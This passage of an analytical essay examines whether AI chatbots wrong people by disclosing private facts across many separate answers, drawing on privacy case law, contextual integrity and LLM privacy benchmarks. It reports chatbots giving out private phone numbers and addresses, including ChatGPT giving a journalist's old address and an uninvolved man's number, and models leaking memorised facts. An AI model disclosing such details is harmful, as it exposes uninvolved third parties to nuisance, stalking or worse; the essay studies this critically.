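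He would also hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. On that approach, a user's request does not excuse the company. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation.

Szpunar's (2026) opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* is useful for judging many answers together, but it gives little guidance on which facts deserve protection. Szpunar would leave chatbots free to repeat the facts in an article, because the publishers' right protects only the way they tell a story, whereas privacy law is about the facts themselves. Szpunar also warned that intellectual property law can deal with only a small part of what AI brings about.

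The user's request should still count. Someone who asks for a former partner's address by name has chosen which private fact to seek, and shares the blame for what follows. The people who called Fernando had asked the chatbot for a pharmacy or a restaurant. Their requests explain why it gave them a phone number, but not why it gave them his. It is hard to see how those requests could make them, rather than the company, responsible for the disclosures.

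The third premise also limits which disclosures a court may add together. The disclosures traced to Google's Gemini Flash and the one traced to OpenAI's ChatGPT would form two courses of conduct because they come from different companies' models, even though they all affect Fernando's phone.

### Whether the same interest is at stake

The hotel case is a good precedent for counting guests together, but the judges did so because they wanted authors to receive an appropriate reward, and the value of an audience grows with its size. That reason doesn't apply to privacy, because listeners don't owe a fee for hearing private information. Two equal exposures can also differ morally. If thirty neighbours each happened to see a man walk into an addiction clinic, they would know as much as if a newspaper had reported it, but nobody would have wronged him.

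The example shows that exposure alone is not a wrong, which is why the argument also requires one responsible party. But the man has the same interest in both cases, since he would prefer that thirty people did not know. The company's knowledge and intentions affect how much to blame it and what it should pay.

A more serious worry is that adding disclosures together would burden ordinary conversation. If courts could add up everything a gossip told friends over ten years, people would have to keep track of whom they had told. The publicity requirement protects this kind of talk. A chatbot company has a weaker claim to that protection, since it is not confiding in anyone. But a rule broad enough to cover its answers could also cover people who talk a lot.

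### Credit reports, one subscriber at a time

Credit agencies sold personal information in separate private transactions long before chatbots existed. Dun & Bradstreet sent a report on Paul Polin, an Oklahoma business consultant, to eight businesses in 1966. It sent a similar report to seven in 1968 and a revised one to two in 1969. The reports listed lawsuits against him over unpaid accounts. Polin and his wife asked the company to stop sending the reports unless it followed Oklahoma's law on credit reports, but it kept sending them.

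In *Polin v. Dun & Bradstreet, Inc* (1985), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the plaintiffs' false light claim. It applied the Restatement's definition and found that publicity was clearly lacking. There were at most 17 recipients, close to the 16 managers in *Bodah*. The contract also required subscribers to keep the information strictly confidential, which made it very unlikely to become public knowledge. Chatbot users make no such promise, so *Polin* is weaker support for an AI company than it first appears. But the case shows that a complaint from the subject does not enlarge the audience.

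Defamation again required far fewer recipients. MTSU's *Dun and Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc* describes a libel suit against the same company over a report, sent to only five clients, that wrongly said a builder had filed for bankruptcy. In 1985 the Supreme Court let the builder's award stand.

Credit agencies usually had another defence. In *Gelman v. Dun & Bradstreet, Inc* (1961), a New York appeals court dismissed a libel claim because the agency had acted in good faith and had sent its report only to subscribers, in confidence and at their request. *Libel and Slander*, a case note on a 1973 decision, records that every state except Idaho and Georgia then gave credit reports a conditional privilege, a protection that an agency loses by abusing it. The agencies needed this privilege because they had published something. A subscriber's request helped to excuse the disclosure,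 but did not make it the subscriber's own act. If the same reasoning applied to chatbots, the user's question would be relevant to whether the company's disclosure was excused, but the company would lack the confidentiality that helped to justify the agencies' privilege.

Congress took a different approach from the courts. In the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, it restricted each disclosure, so that nobody had to add them up. Section 604 limits when a consumer reporting agency may disclose a consumer's report, and a single sale to a buyer with no permitted purpose can break the law. The FTC (2000), the US consumer-protection regulator, has described protecting the privacy of people's financial data as one of the Act's principal goals. However, the Act covers consumer reporting agencies, and a general chatbot is not obviously one of them.

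*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021, reproduced on FindLaw) shows the limits of adding across people. TransUnion, a credit agency, had compared only first and last names when it flagged consumers as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A class of 8,185 people sued. Both sides agreed that, during a seven-month period, TransUnion had sent potential creditors reports on 1,853 of them and had not sent out the other 6,332 files. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 had suffered the concrete harm a plaintiff needs to seek damages in federal court. Justice Kavanaugh compared the other files to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

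By that reasoning, a fact stored in a model's weights that hasn't reached anyone has not yet caused the kind of harm that supports a damages claim, however many people's facts the model holds. The class argued that TransUnion must have sent out many of the other reports during the full 46 months for which they sought damages. The majority called this a serious argument but found the inferences too weak. A court could likewise reject a claim that relies on a statistical estimate that a chatbot has probably disclosed a fact. The ruling leaves room for an order against future disclosures if the risk is imminent and substantial, and state courts can set their own rules on who may sue.

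### Search results for a name

A search engine also answers people one at a time. In *Google Spain* (2014), the European Court of Justice considered a complaint from Mario Costeja González that Google searches for his name returned links to two 1998 notices in the newspaper La Vanguardia about an auction of his property to recover social security debts. The court held that Google could be required to remove the links from the results for his name, even if the newspaper's pages were lawful and stayed online.

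The judges relied on the fact that any internet user could enter a name and receive a structured overview of that person's life, which would otherwise have been very hard to put together. They did not ask how many people had searched for him. Their concern was that the information had been assembled, and the number of people who could look made this more serious. A chatbot that writes a short biography of a private individual also assembles information about them, and the reader doesn't have to open the links.

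*Google Spain* is weaker support for adding up disclosures than it may seem. The court was applying data protection law, which has no publicity requirement, so it did not have to decide whether separate disclosures together amount to publicity. The remedy also applied to searches for a person's name. Nobody had searched for Fernando by name, and removing every link about him from those searches would not have kept his number out of answers about pharmacies.

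### Whether tiny contributions can make a wrong

It may seem odd that a thousand answers to strangers could wrong somebody if no single answer does noticeable harm. Philosophers have argued about this kind of case since at least Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom turned a switch a thousand times on a different victim's machine. No single turn made the pain perceptibly worse, but by the end it was severe. Later, each torturer instead pressed a button that turned the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffered as much as before, but each "harmless torturer" could truthfully say that he had made nobody's pain perceptibly worse.

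Parfit thought the harmless torturers still act wrongly. He argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), denied that the individual acts are harmless. If a victim feels fine at the start, is in agony after a thousand turns, and is asked how he feels after each one, his answer must change at some point. Some turn therefore makes a difference, and each torturer risks being the one who makes it. Kagan applied the same reasoning to a butcher who orders chickens in batches of 25. A customer who buys one chicken has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect is one more chicken ordered.

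Julia Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that Kagan had not ruled out the troublesome cases. A victim might give a different answer after some turn without feeling any worse. And because terms like "in pain" have no sharp boundaries, a series of steps may lead from comfort to agony even though no single step makes him worse off.

Harms that need only one recipient fit Kagan's account well. Each disclosure of a home address carries a small chance of reaching someone who will misuse it, so each has an expected harm, and these add up as they do in Kagan's chicken example. Becoming public knowledge looks more like Nefsky's cases. A fact is still obscure when one stranger knows it and public when a million do, but hardly anyone would say that any particular stranger made it public.

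The hard question in the debate between Kagan and Nefsky is why one person should refrain from contributing when many others will continue. A chatbot company can't use that excuse, at least for its own product, because it makes all the contributions itself. It is like a torturer in the Bad Old Days, who turned the switch a thousand times on the same victim. Nobody would excuse him by considering each turn separately. The users are closer to the harmless torturers, though even that comparison is unfair to people who only wanted ordinary information, such as a pharmacy's phone number.

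Competition brings back part of the old problem, since each company can say that the other's chatbot would keep the calls coming. But a company that fixed its own model would still stop its share of the calls, and reducing nuisance calls is worthwhile even if some continue.

The comparison with a torturer is also too harsh because the torturer decides to turn the switch each time. People at a chatbot company decide only whether to release a model, what to filter and how to respond to complaints, so a single decision can lead to every later disclosure.

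## Contextual integrity: judging the flow instead of counting recipients

Adding disclosures together makes sense only if each one contributes something bad. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology at Cornell Tech, developed the theory of contextual integrity, which offers a way to judge a disclosure on its own. Under this theory, people keep their privacy as long as information about them flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. A disclosure to one person can break those norms, even though some disclosures to a whole city don't.

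In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) tried to explain what is wrong with public surveillance. Street cameras and shopper cards collect facts that people had not kept secret, so theories that protect only secret or sensitive information gave little basis for objecting to them. She argued that both collecting and sharing information must suit the context. Her book *Privacy in Context* (2010) gives a fuller account.

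A context is an area of social life with its own roles and purposes, such as healthcare, education or commerce. Patients tell doctors about their symptoms, and a doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. The norms of healthcare determine who may learn about the symptoms, so nobody has to decide whether symptoms are private in general. Nissenbaum (2007) offered contextual integrity as a framework for evaluating flows of information, not as a full definition of privacy.

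### The five parameters of a flow

Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, list five parameters that a privacy norm must specify:

- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty.

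A description of an information flow identifies people by role, such as "the patient's employer" or "a bank", and is ambiguous if any parameter is missing. For example, no one can judge whether revealing a phone number is acceptable without knowing whose number it is, who reveals it, to whom and on what condition.

For *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, a Gizmodo article published in May 2026, the journalist Matt Novak asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave him a number he had used for many years before moving to Australia, along with his former home address. Both apparently came from a PDF of a public-records request he had sent to the FTC in 2016. The other four chatbots refused to give a private number.

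Novak compared this with the printed phone book, which once brought a near-complete list of a city's names, addresses and numbers to every home. The three flows carry almost the same facts:

| | Records request, 2016 | Printed phone book | ChatGPT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Novak, as a person requesting records | A telephone subscriber | Anybody whose details the chatbot can find |
| Sender | Novak himself | The phone company | A chatbot that OpenAI runs |
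| Recipient | FTC staff | Households in the same city | Anyone who asks |
| Information type | Contact details | Name, current address and number | Name, old address and old number |
| Transmission principle | To let the agency reply | A routine listing that subscribers could decline | On request, with no reason required and no notice to the subject |

A phone book gave publicity to its contents in the fullest legal sense because it reached nearly everyone in town, yet people considered it normal. Subscribers knew they were listed and could ask not to be. Most people who could look up a number had also listed their own, and reciprocity is one of the transmission principles that Engelmann and Nissenbaum mention. ChatGPT changed the recipient and the transmission principle. Novak had written his address on a form so that an agency could answer him, and ten years later a chatbot would give it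 to strangers anywhere.

Novak was the recipient in the test, so those two answers told nobody anything new. Only Grok remarked that he was asking about himself, which suggests that ChatGPT would have given another user much the same answer. The clearer wrong came when Novak asked for another number in California and ChatGPT gave him that of a different Matt Novak in the Los Angeles area, who had no part in the test.

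### Why "publicly available" is not enough

An AI company can reply that Novak's details were already on the web. Engelmann and Nissenbaum criticise this defence and name OpenAI and Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, as firms that have defended their practices by calling the data they collect publicly available. Data brokers have long used the same argument to justify building files on people from public records. The defence describes the information but leaves out the recipient and the transmission principle.

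Contextual integrity departs most clearly from the publicity tort when information is already public. Novak's tort claim would probably fail because the PDF was already open to the public. Contextual integrity treats the PDF and ChatGPT's answer as separate flows, so the answer can violate privacy even if the PDF was acceptable. Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin, a business ethicist, tested whether ordinary people think this way by surveying opinions about information in government records. Nissenbaum (2025) later said in a lecture that they found people have privacy expectations even for those records.

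### When a new practice may override an old norm

Norms change, and the theory would be useless if every change counted as a violation. Nissenbaum therefore starts by favouring entrenched norms, the ones people in a context already live by. A practice that departs from them is presumed to be a violation unless its defenders can show that it does better than the norm it replaces.

Her 2010 book divides that comparison into two parts. The first covers general moral and political values, including harm to the subject, autonomy, fairness and the balance of power between the parties. The second covers the context's own purposes. For example, a hospital's electronic records may reach staff who would never have seen a paper file, and that change is justified if it improves care without leading patients to hide their symptoms.

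ChatGPT's answer about Novak does badly on both parts. A former address could help an old friend or a lawyer with papers to serve, but it could also help a stalker, and ChatGPT does not find out which one is asking. Public-records laws exist so that people can learn what their government does. Giving a requester's home address to strangers does not serve that purpose, and it could discourage some people from filing requests.

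### Whether the theory can count

A theory that judges each flow separately seems unable to account for totals. Suppose a librarian helps a visitor find the PDF of Novak's request. The subject, the information and its source are the same as in one ChatGPT answer, and hardly anybody would say the librarian had wronged Novak. If ChatGPT's answer were equivalent, a million such answers would be a million innocent flows, and the theory could not explain why anyone should object.

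The two flows differ in the recipient. The theory describes actors by role, so the librarian's recipient is a visitor to the building whom the librarian can question or turn away, while the chatbot's recipient is anyone who asks. This is already true when the first user types the question, because the role describes how the system treats people in general. Engelmann and Nissenbaum apply the parameters to whole practices, such as ad targeting or facial recognition, as well as to the individual flows within them.

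On this reading, scale matters because it changes the kind of flow, and no one has to count recipients. Like the majority's rule in *Yath*, though, the theory does not distinguish a fact that ChatGPT gives in every answer from one it hardly ever gives. Both practices are wrong under the theory, but it does not measure how much worse the first is.

Some norms seem to limit how many people may be told something. A woman who tells her brother about a miscarriage may expect him to tell his wife, but not thirty of his colleagues. The number matters less here than it seems to, because even one colleague would be the wrong recipient.

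### Unsettled norms

Critics can object that nobody yet knows what the norms for chatbots are. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, explain why contextual integrity is hard to apply to chatbots. Developers used to build a system for one purpose, so its context was fixed, but the same chatbot now corrects grammar and gives medical guidance. Their paper is about the privacy of what users type, but the difficulty also applies to answers about other people. Engelmann and Nissenbaum concede that no norm covers some flows, so whether those flows are appropriate may have no definite answer.

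The objection is weaker than it first appears, because the norms for sharing a fact often come from the context where the fact originated. A diagnosis comes from healthcare whether a nurse, a newspaper or a chatbot repeats it, so there is no need to define a chatbot context first. Nissenbaum argued similarly in 2011 that context-specific norms should limit what websites collect, with whom they share it and under what conditions. Engelmann and Nissenbaum add that a flow can be legitimate or illegitimate even without an entrenched norm, depending on whether it supports the purposes of its context. Developers may also agree more than the objection suggests, since four of the five chatbots refused Novak's request. However, that was one tester asking about one person, and Perplexity withheld his phone number while freely giving out his username on Signal, a messaging app.

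Fernando's case is harder because, if a model generated his number by chance, the number had no original context whose norms could apply. The flow still has a subject, a recipient and a type of information, and sending a pharmacy's customers to a private mobile phone serves no obvious purpose. But that judgement is based on the purposes of commerce, not on any entrenched norm about invented phone numbers.

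### Norms that a company creates by breaking them

A different objection is that a violation can become legitimate by continuing long enough. If chatbots give out home addresses for ten years, people will come to expect it, and the practice will count as acceptable under a theory based on entrenched norms. Novak observes that phone numbers, once routinely listed in the phone book, are now closely guarded secrets. Expectations could also shift back.

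Engelmann and Nissenbaum answer by separating two meanings of "norm": what people usually do or expect, and what they ought to do. Entrenchment establishes a norm only in the first sense. Whether the norm is legitimate depends on whether it supports the ends and values of its context, so a company cannot make a practice legitimate just by repeating it. Engelmann and Nissenbaum still regard data brokers' scraping of public records as unjustified, even though it has gone on for decades.

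This answer depends on people agreeing about what a context is for, and they often don't. A landlord may think rental records are for identifying bad tenants, while a tenant may think they are for documenting payments. Engelmann and Nissenbaum ask why the companies that build AI models should have sole authority over which inferences are legitimate, and the same question applies to disclosures. They don't say who should have that authority instead. The landlord and tenant can both use the theory's vocabulary to state their positions, but a regulator or court would still have to choose between them.

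### How well language models follow these norms

Researchers have turned the theory into tests for language models. Most of the tests concern assistants that write on a user's behalf, rather than public chatbots that answer questions about strangers. Both need the skill these tests measure, which is recognising when a fact suitable for one recipient is wrong for another.

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) created ten fictional people and stored about 147 facts on each in an assistant's memory, including details of their health, money and legal troubles. The assistant then carried out about 46 tasks per person, writing messages for them to recipients such as a landlord, loan officer or doctor. The researchers had GPT-5 judge, from three viewpoints ranging from very strict about privacy to unconcerned, whether each fact belonged in each message. They scored only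 the pairings on which all three viewpoints agreed.

A fact counted as a violation if it reached even one recipient who should not have had it. GPT-5 leaked 0.1 percent of the facts after one task and 9.6 percent after 40. When the researchers ran the same prompts five times, the share rose to 25.1 percent. The chance of at least one leak grows with each attempt, so repeated use uncovers leaks that a single test would miss.

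If GPT-5 had leaked the same facts every time, five runs would have exposed the same 9.6 percent as one run did. If every fact had been equally likely to leak in each run, five runs would have exposed about 40 percent. The actual result was between the two, so some facts were much more likely to leak than others, but chance still affected whether many of them leaked.

All eight models in the main comparison leaked a substantial share over five runs, from 14.8 percent for GPT-4o to 69.1 percent for Qwen-3 32B, an open model from Alibaba. GPT-4o leaked the least, but its messages included only 44 percent of the facts that the tasks required. Under stricter privacy instructions, GPT-5 also left out necessary facts along with inappropriate ones. *CI-Work*, a 2026 benchmark of workplace assistants, reports a similar trade-off, with violation rates between 15.8 and 50.9 percent and more violations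 among the assistants that did their tasks better. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless additional training after release can weaken a model's ability to judge what fits the context, so that it might, for example, mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

*CIMemories* tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The facts it used were also about the user for whom the assistant was writing messages. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to disclosures about third parties. It has 97 short scenarios in which someone is about to share material about several people, such as a group chat or a contact list. The researchers asked eight open models, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families, to explain and judge each situation.

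Six of the eight models recognised more than 90 percent of the time that the information belonged to several people. Seven scored below 74 percent at identifying the other people affected, and five scored below 77 percent when asked whether the sharing was appropriate. The correct answer to that question was always no, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100 percent. A low score can therefore reveal carelessness, but a high score doesn't show that a model can tell appropriate sharing from inappropriate sharing.

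Both *CIMemories* and *IDP-Bench* rely on language models to create the scenarios and grade the answers. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) instead collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of AI assistant responses, in situations where current models leak information. Annotators marked whether each response disclosed something sensitive, whether it omitted something useful, and which of the two they preferred.

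Two annotators agreed 78.4 percent of the time on whether a response leaked information. Chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time, and they scored 0.558 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This bears on the objection that norms are unsettled. It is some evidence that people agree a good deal about what an assistant may reveal, but the two annotators still disagreed about more than a fifth of responses. They saw only the finished responses, not the assistant's full record of the task, which may account for some of the disagreement.

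Tamber and colleagues then trained small open models on the annotations, and the models improved on the team's own benchmark and on others. A model trained this way learns what annotators expect, which is a norm in the descriptive sense. If most annotators had grown used to a bad practice, the model would learn that expectation too.

### OpenAI's rules for its own models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) included a rule against answering requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is available somewhere online. Under the rule, whether information is private depends partly on context. In an example from the first edition, published in 2024, the model may give a public official's office phone number but should withhold their personal number.

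OpenAI's Model Spec comes close to contextual integrity. It rejects the "publicly available" defence and distinguishes between two phone numbers by the role in which their owner uses them. ChatGPT's answers to Novak in May 2026 appear to breach the Spec. That March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had acknowledged that the company's production models did not yet fully follow it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had measured the gap in older models using 920 prompts based on 46 statements in the Spec. GPT-4.1 rated about 76 percent of its own answers as compliant.

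The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. It reorganises the guidance around five values, including harm minimization and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Care includes attending to the circumstances of people affected and following relevant social and professional norms (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The update also added a default on following social norms. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them "philosophically and practically similar", so the older privacy rule probably survives in substance.

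A rule about norms protects third parties only if users cannot switch it off. In OpenAI's scheme, hard rules bind everyone, while users and developers can change defaults. The scheme settles conflicts among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, but the person whose address a user wants gives no instructions and does not know about the session. A default that yields to the user's wishes therefore offers that person little protection. The Spec's older privacy rule protects third parties better because it limits what the model may reveal, whatever the user wants.

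### A wrong at the first recipient

Under contextual integrity, a disclosure can be wrong as soon as one unsuitable person receives it. The 16 managers who received Lakeville's fax probably did not need their colleagues' Social Security numbers for their jobs, so the company would have wronged its employees when the first manager read the list. Fernando likewise had a complaint after the first misdirected customer and did not need to find the others to establish it.

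The number of recipients then measures how serious the wrong is. Eight misdirected customers are worse than one, and eight thousand would make his phone unusable. But a proper flow stays proper however many people receive the information. A chatbot that gives a senator's office number to a million people causes no privacy harm, because each disclosure is acceptable.

If courts enforced a threshold this low, it would burden ordinary conversation even more than adding up disclosures would, because people often break small informational norms, for example by mentioning a colleague's salary. Contextual integrity is better suited to deciding what a chatbot company should prevent than when it should pay damages. It also works best when someone can identify a particular flow and say what is wrong with it, which is difficult if every answer is harmless and only the collection reveals something.

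## The mosaic theory: harmless fragments that make a revealing whole

The mosaic theory holds that a piece of information can deserve protection even if it is harmless by itself, because someone could combine it with other pieces to learn something that none of them reveals alone. In the United States, government agencies have used the theory to justify withholding documents from the public, and criminal defendants have used it to challenge government tracking of their movements.

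Jaffer (2010) points out in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact. But lawyers usually offer it as an argument, and people disagree about whether the fact that fragments can add up justifies withholding a particular fragment or restricting whoever collects it.

### Withholding a harmless document

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from US federal agencies, though some records are exempt. In 1977 a lawyer and a doctor from the campaign group Public Citizen asked the CIA who had done research for MKULTRA, a secret programme on controlling human behaviour. At least 185 private researchers at 80 institutions had taken part.

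In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names because the researchers were intelligence sources. It also let the agency withhold the names of their institutions. A university's name alone does not identify a researcher, but the Court accepted that an observer who knew about the project could use it to work out which of the university's scientists had been involved. The justices reasoned that what "may seem trivial to the uninformed" may matter greatly to someone with a broader view.

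David Pozen traced this line of cases in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, a 2005 note in the Yale Law Journal. He found that agencies had asserted the theory more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pozen thought the theory essentially valid but open to abuse, because agencies were using it to make claims that nobody could disprove. A judge can't show that no adversary holds the missing piece, and the agency can say that naming the piece would reveal the secret. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely instead of deferring to the agency.

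A chatbot company that followed the CIA's approach would refuse to disclose any harmless fact that a user might combine with others, which covers almost every fact about anybody. The company doesn't know what a user has already learned elsewhere, so it could justify any refusal and nobody could prove it wrong. The approach makes more sense for people with a known reason to hide. The town where a woman now lives is usually a trivial fact, but it may be all that a violent former partner still needs to find her.

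### Twenty-eight days on public roads

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search. Since the 1960s, courts have counted an intrusion on a reasonable expectation of privacy as a search. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that police had not conducted a search when they used a radio beeper to help follow a car, because anyone could have watched the car on the public road.

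In 2005 police attached a GPS tracker to a Jeep used by Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner they suspected of dealing drugs, and recorded its movements for 28 days. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, held in *United States v. Maynard* (2010) that this was a search, even though every journey took place in public.

The judges gave two reasons. The first was that Jones had not really exposed the whole month of journeys to anyone, because the chance that one stranger would see all of them was practically nil. Even if a stranger had an independent one in ten chance of seeing him each day, the chance of seeing him on all 28 days would be one in 10<sup>28</sup>. The second was that the whole reveals more than its parts. One visit to a bar means little, but a month of movements can show that somebody drinks heavily or has stopped going to church.

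The court supported its second reason with the passage about trivial information from *CIA v. Sims*, which the blog emptywheel quotes in *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*. The government had used this argument to defend secrecy, and the court used it against government surveillance.

When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), the majority ruled against the police on the narrower ground that they had trespassed on the vehicle. But five justices, in two separate opinions, thought long-term tracking invaded privacy even without a trespass. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, did not say when the tracking became a search, only that it surely did before the end of four weeks.

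*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended the reasoning to records of the phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to. One phone company handed over 127 days of records, averaging 101 locations a day, and police ordered seven days of records from another. The Court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search and left open whether obtaining fewer would be. Tokson (2020), who compiled a database of decisions citing the case, reports in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* that lower courts then divided over the mosaic theory.

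### Two hours in *Chatrie*

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police got a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around that time. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users. It then provided two hours of movements, inside and outside that area, for nine of them, and finally named three, including Okello Chatrie.

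The data came from Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, or 720 times a day. Two hours produced about 60 readings, compared with roughly 700 in a week at the average rate in Carpenter. The government argued that such a short period revealed too little to count as a search.

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. Justice Kagan, writing for five of the six, pointed out that a single trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can be private. More fundamentally, she wrote, Fourth Amendment protection does not begin only when an intrusion has gone too far. The police had picked their two hours from a record of everywhere the phone had been, so taking only a small amount did little to limit their power.

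| Case | What police used | Length of tracking | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* (1983) | Radio beeper in a car | Hours | No |
| *Maynard* (2010) and *Jones* (2012) | GPS device on a car | 28 days | Yes |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Phone-mast records | 7 days sufficed | Yes |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google Location History | 2 hours | Yes |

Under the mosaic theory, small steps that are not searches on their own can together amount to a search. *Chatrie* makes this aggregation unnecessary for phone location records because the first step is already a search. Justice Alito objected in dissent that the majority had abandoned the distinction between brief and prolonged tracking on which *Carpenter* relied. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the outcome but wanted to base it on Chatrie's ownership of the data. He asked why an hour or two of digital tracking should invade privacy when an officer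 could follow the same man for the same time without a warrant.

These decisions do not bind chatbot companies, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. But the majority's reasoning suggests a way to think about chatbots. When someone can choose any part of a large store of personal information, the amount they choose is a poor measure of their power over the people in it. Similarly, the majority's rule in *Yath* depended on whether the public could see a page, not on how many people looked.

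### Practical obscurity

The Supreme Court had already treated the gathering of scattered facts as a privacy harm in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS journalist and the Reporters Committee had asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family, whose company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the records of three after their deaths but withheld those of the fourth, Charles Medico.

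The FBI held "rap sheets" on more than 24 million people, listing their arrests, charges and convictions. Many of the entries were already public in some courthouse or police station, so the journalists argued that Medico had little privacy left to protect.

The Court disagreed. It saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses and local archives might find and a computerised summary held in one place. The scattered records were open to anyone, but finding them took so much work that hardly anyone would try, a condition the justices called practical obscurity. Collecting the records removed that protection, so releasing the summary would be an unwarranted invasion of Medico's privacy.

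*Reporters Committee* fits chatbots better than the police cases do, because the person asking was an ordinary member of the public and the facts were public. The Court did not need to decide how many people would read the summary. *Google Spain* later took a similar view of search results for a person's name. But *Reporters Committee* interpreted an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which gave the FBI a reason to withhold its summary but did not give Medico a right to sue anyone who compiled one from courthouse files.

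### Kerr's objections

The law professor Orin Kerr is the best-known critic of the mosaic theory in police cases. Soon after *Maynard* was decided, he asked how much surveillance it takes to count as a search (quoted in *Applying the Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment to Disclosure of Stored Records*, 2011). In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012), he argued that courts should reject the theory and keep judging each step of an investigation separately. Otherwise, they would have to decide where to draw the line, which steps to group together and how long an investigation must last, with little to guide them.

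An officer who read Alito's opinion in *Jones* would know that four weeks of tracking was too long but not whether ten days was. One reply to this line-drawing problem is that courts can choose a number, as *Carpenter* did with seven days.

In *When Enough is Enough* (Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues, 2014), a group of lawyers and computer scientists argued that machine learning could show whether the mosaic theory has a scientific basis and, if so, at what point a mosaic forms. Bellovin noted in *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) that Kerr had criticised the paper. Even if such a point exists, it may differ between kinds of fact, so a court would still have to decide which kind mattered.

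For chatbots, the corresponding question is how many facts make a profile. What someone could do with the combined facts is a better measure than their number, though it is harder to write into a rule. Ten facts about a scientist's published research reveal nothing private, while a home address and the hours when the house is empty are enough for a burglar.

Deciding which requests to group together is harder for chatbots than for police. In a footnote in *Chatrie*, the majority asked whether officers limited to six hours of data could request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., and whether simultaneous state and federal investigations would double the allowance. A chatbot user could ask ChatGPT where a woman works and Gemini when she goes to the gym, and neither company would see both questions. The user could also ask one chatbot both questions from different accounts.

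A company also can't see what a user already knew before the session. A neighbour who knows where someone lives may need only one more fact, so the answer that completes the profile may look the most harmless. In police cases, the natural solution is to assess together everything that one investigation collects. A chatbot company could at least do this with everything it tells one account, which would be easier if the chatbot remembered past conversations. A determined user could still get round this, but the company would catch some cases that it would miss by checking each answer separately.

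Kerr's question about duration matters less for chatbots. In *Jones*, police needed 28 days to gather 28 days of movements, so time was a rough measure of how much they knew. One chatbot answer can cover twenty years of someone's life in a few seconds. The link between time and knowledge was already weaker in *Carpenter*, where police could obtain past records of a person they had never followed.

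Old facts can make a profile both less accurate and more intrusive, for example when it combines a former address with a forgotten conviction.

*Chatrie* avoids all three questions by protecting even a single reading of a phone's location. Location records are one sensitive kind of data, but the facts a chatbot gives out range from a diagnosis to the name of someone's football team, so the rule couldn't apply to all of them. A company could still adopt it for a few types of information, such as a private individual's home address, without working out how many other facts the user had collected.

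### Many users, each with one piece

In each of these cases, one party would end up with all the fragments. The police had Jones's whole month, and the journalists would have had all of Medico's record. If 28 officers had each followed Jones for one day and never spoken to one another, none of them would have learned his habits, and the reasoning in *Maynard* would give no ground for calling their surveillance a search.

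A chatbot's users are in the same position as those officers when each learns a different fact about someone in a separate session. The theory explains why one person who knew all the facts would be dangerous, but no such person exists. Users could still pool these facts, for example by posting screenshots in the same group chat. The pooling would then cause the harm, using facts the chatbot had supplied.

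The mosaic theory applies even less when chatbots repeat the same disclosure. The eight people known to have reached Fernando all had the same information, his phone number. If they had compared what they knew, they would have learned that chatbots were giving out the number, but nothing more about him.

An AI company could itself be the collector, since it may keep records of everything its chatbot has told its users. By searching those records, it could combine a set of facts that no single user had received. That risk is a reason to restrict how long the company keeps the records and who may read them. But being able to combine the facts doesn't mean the company has told anyone the whole story, so it doesn't help a plaintiff who needs to prove publicity.

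### One user with a chatbot that searches

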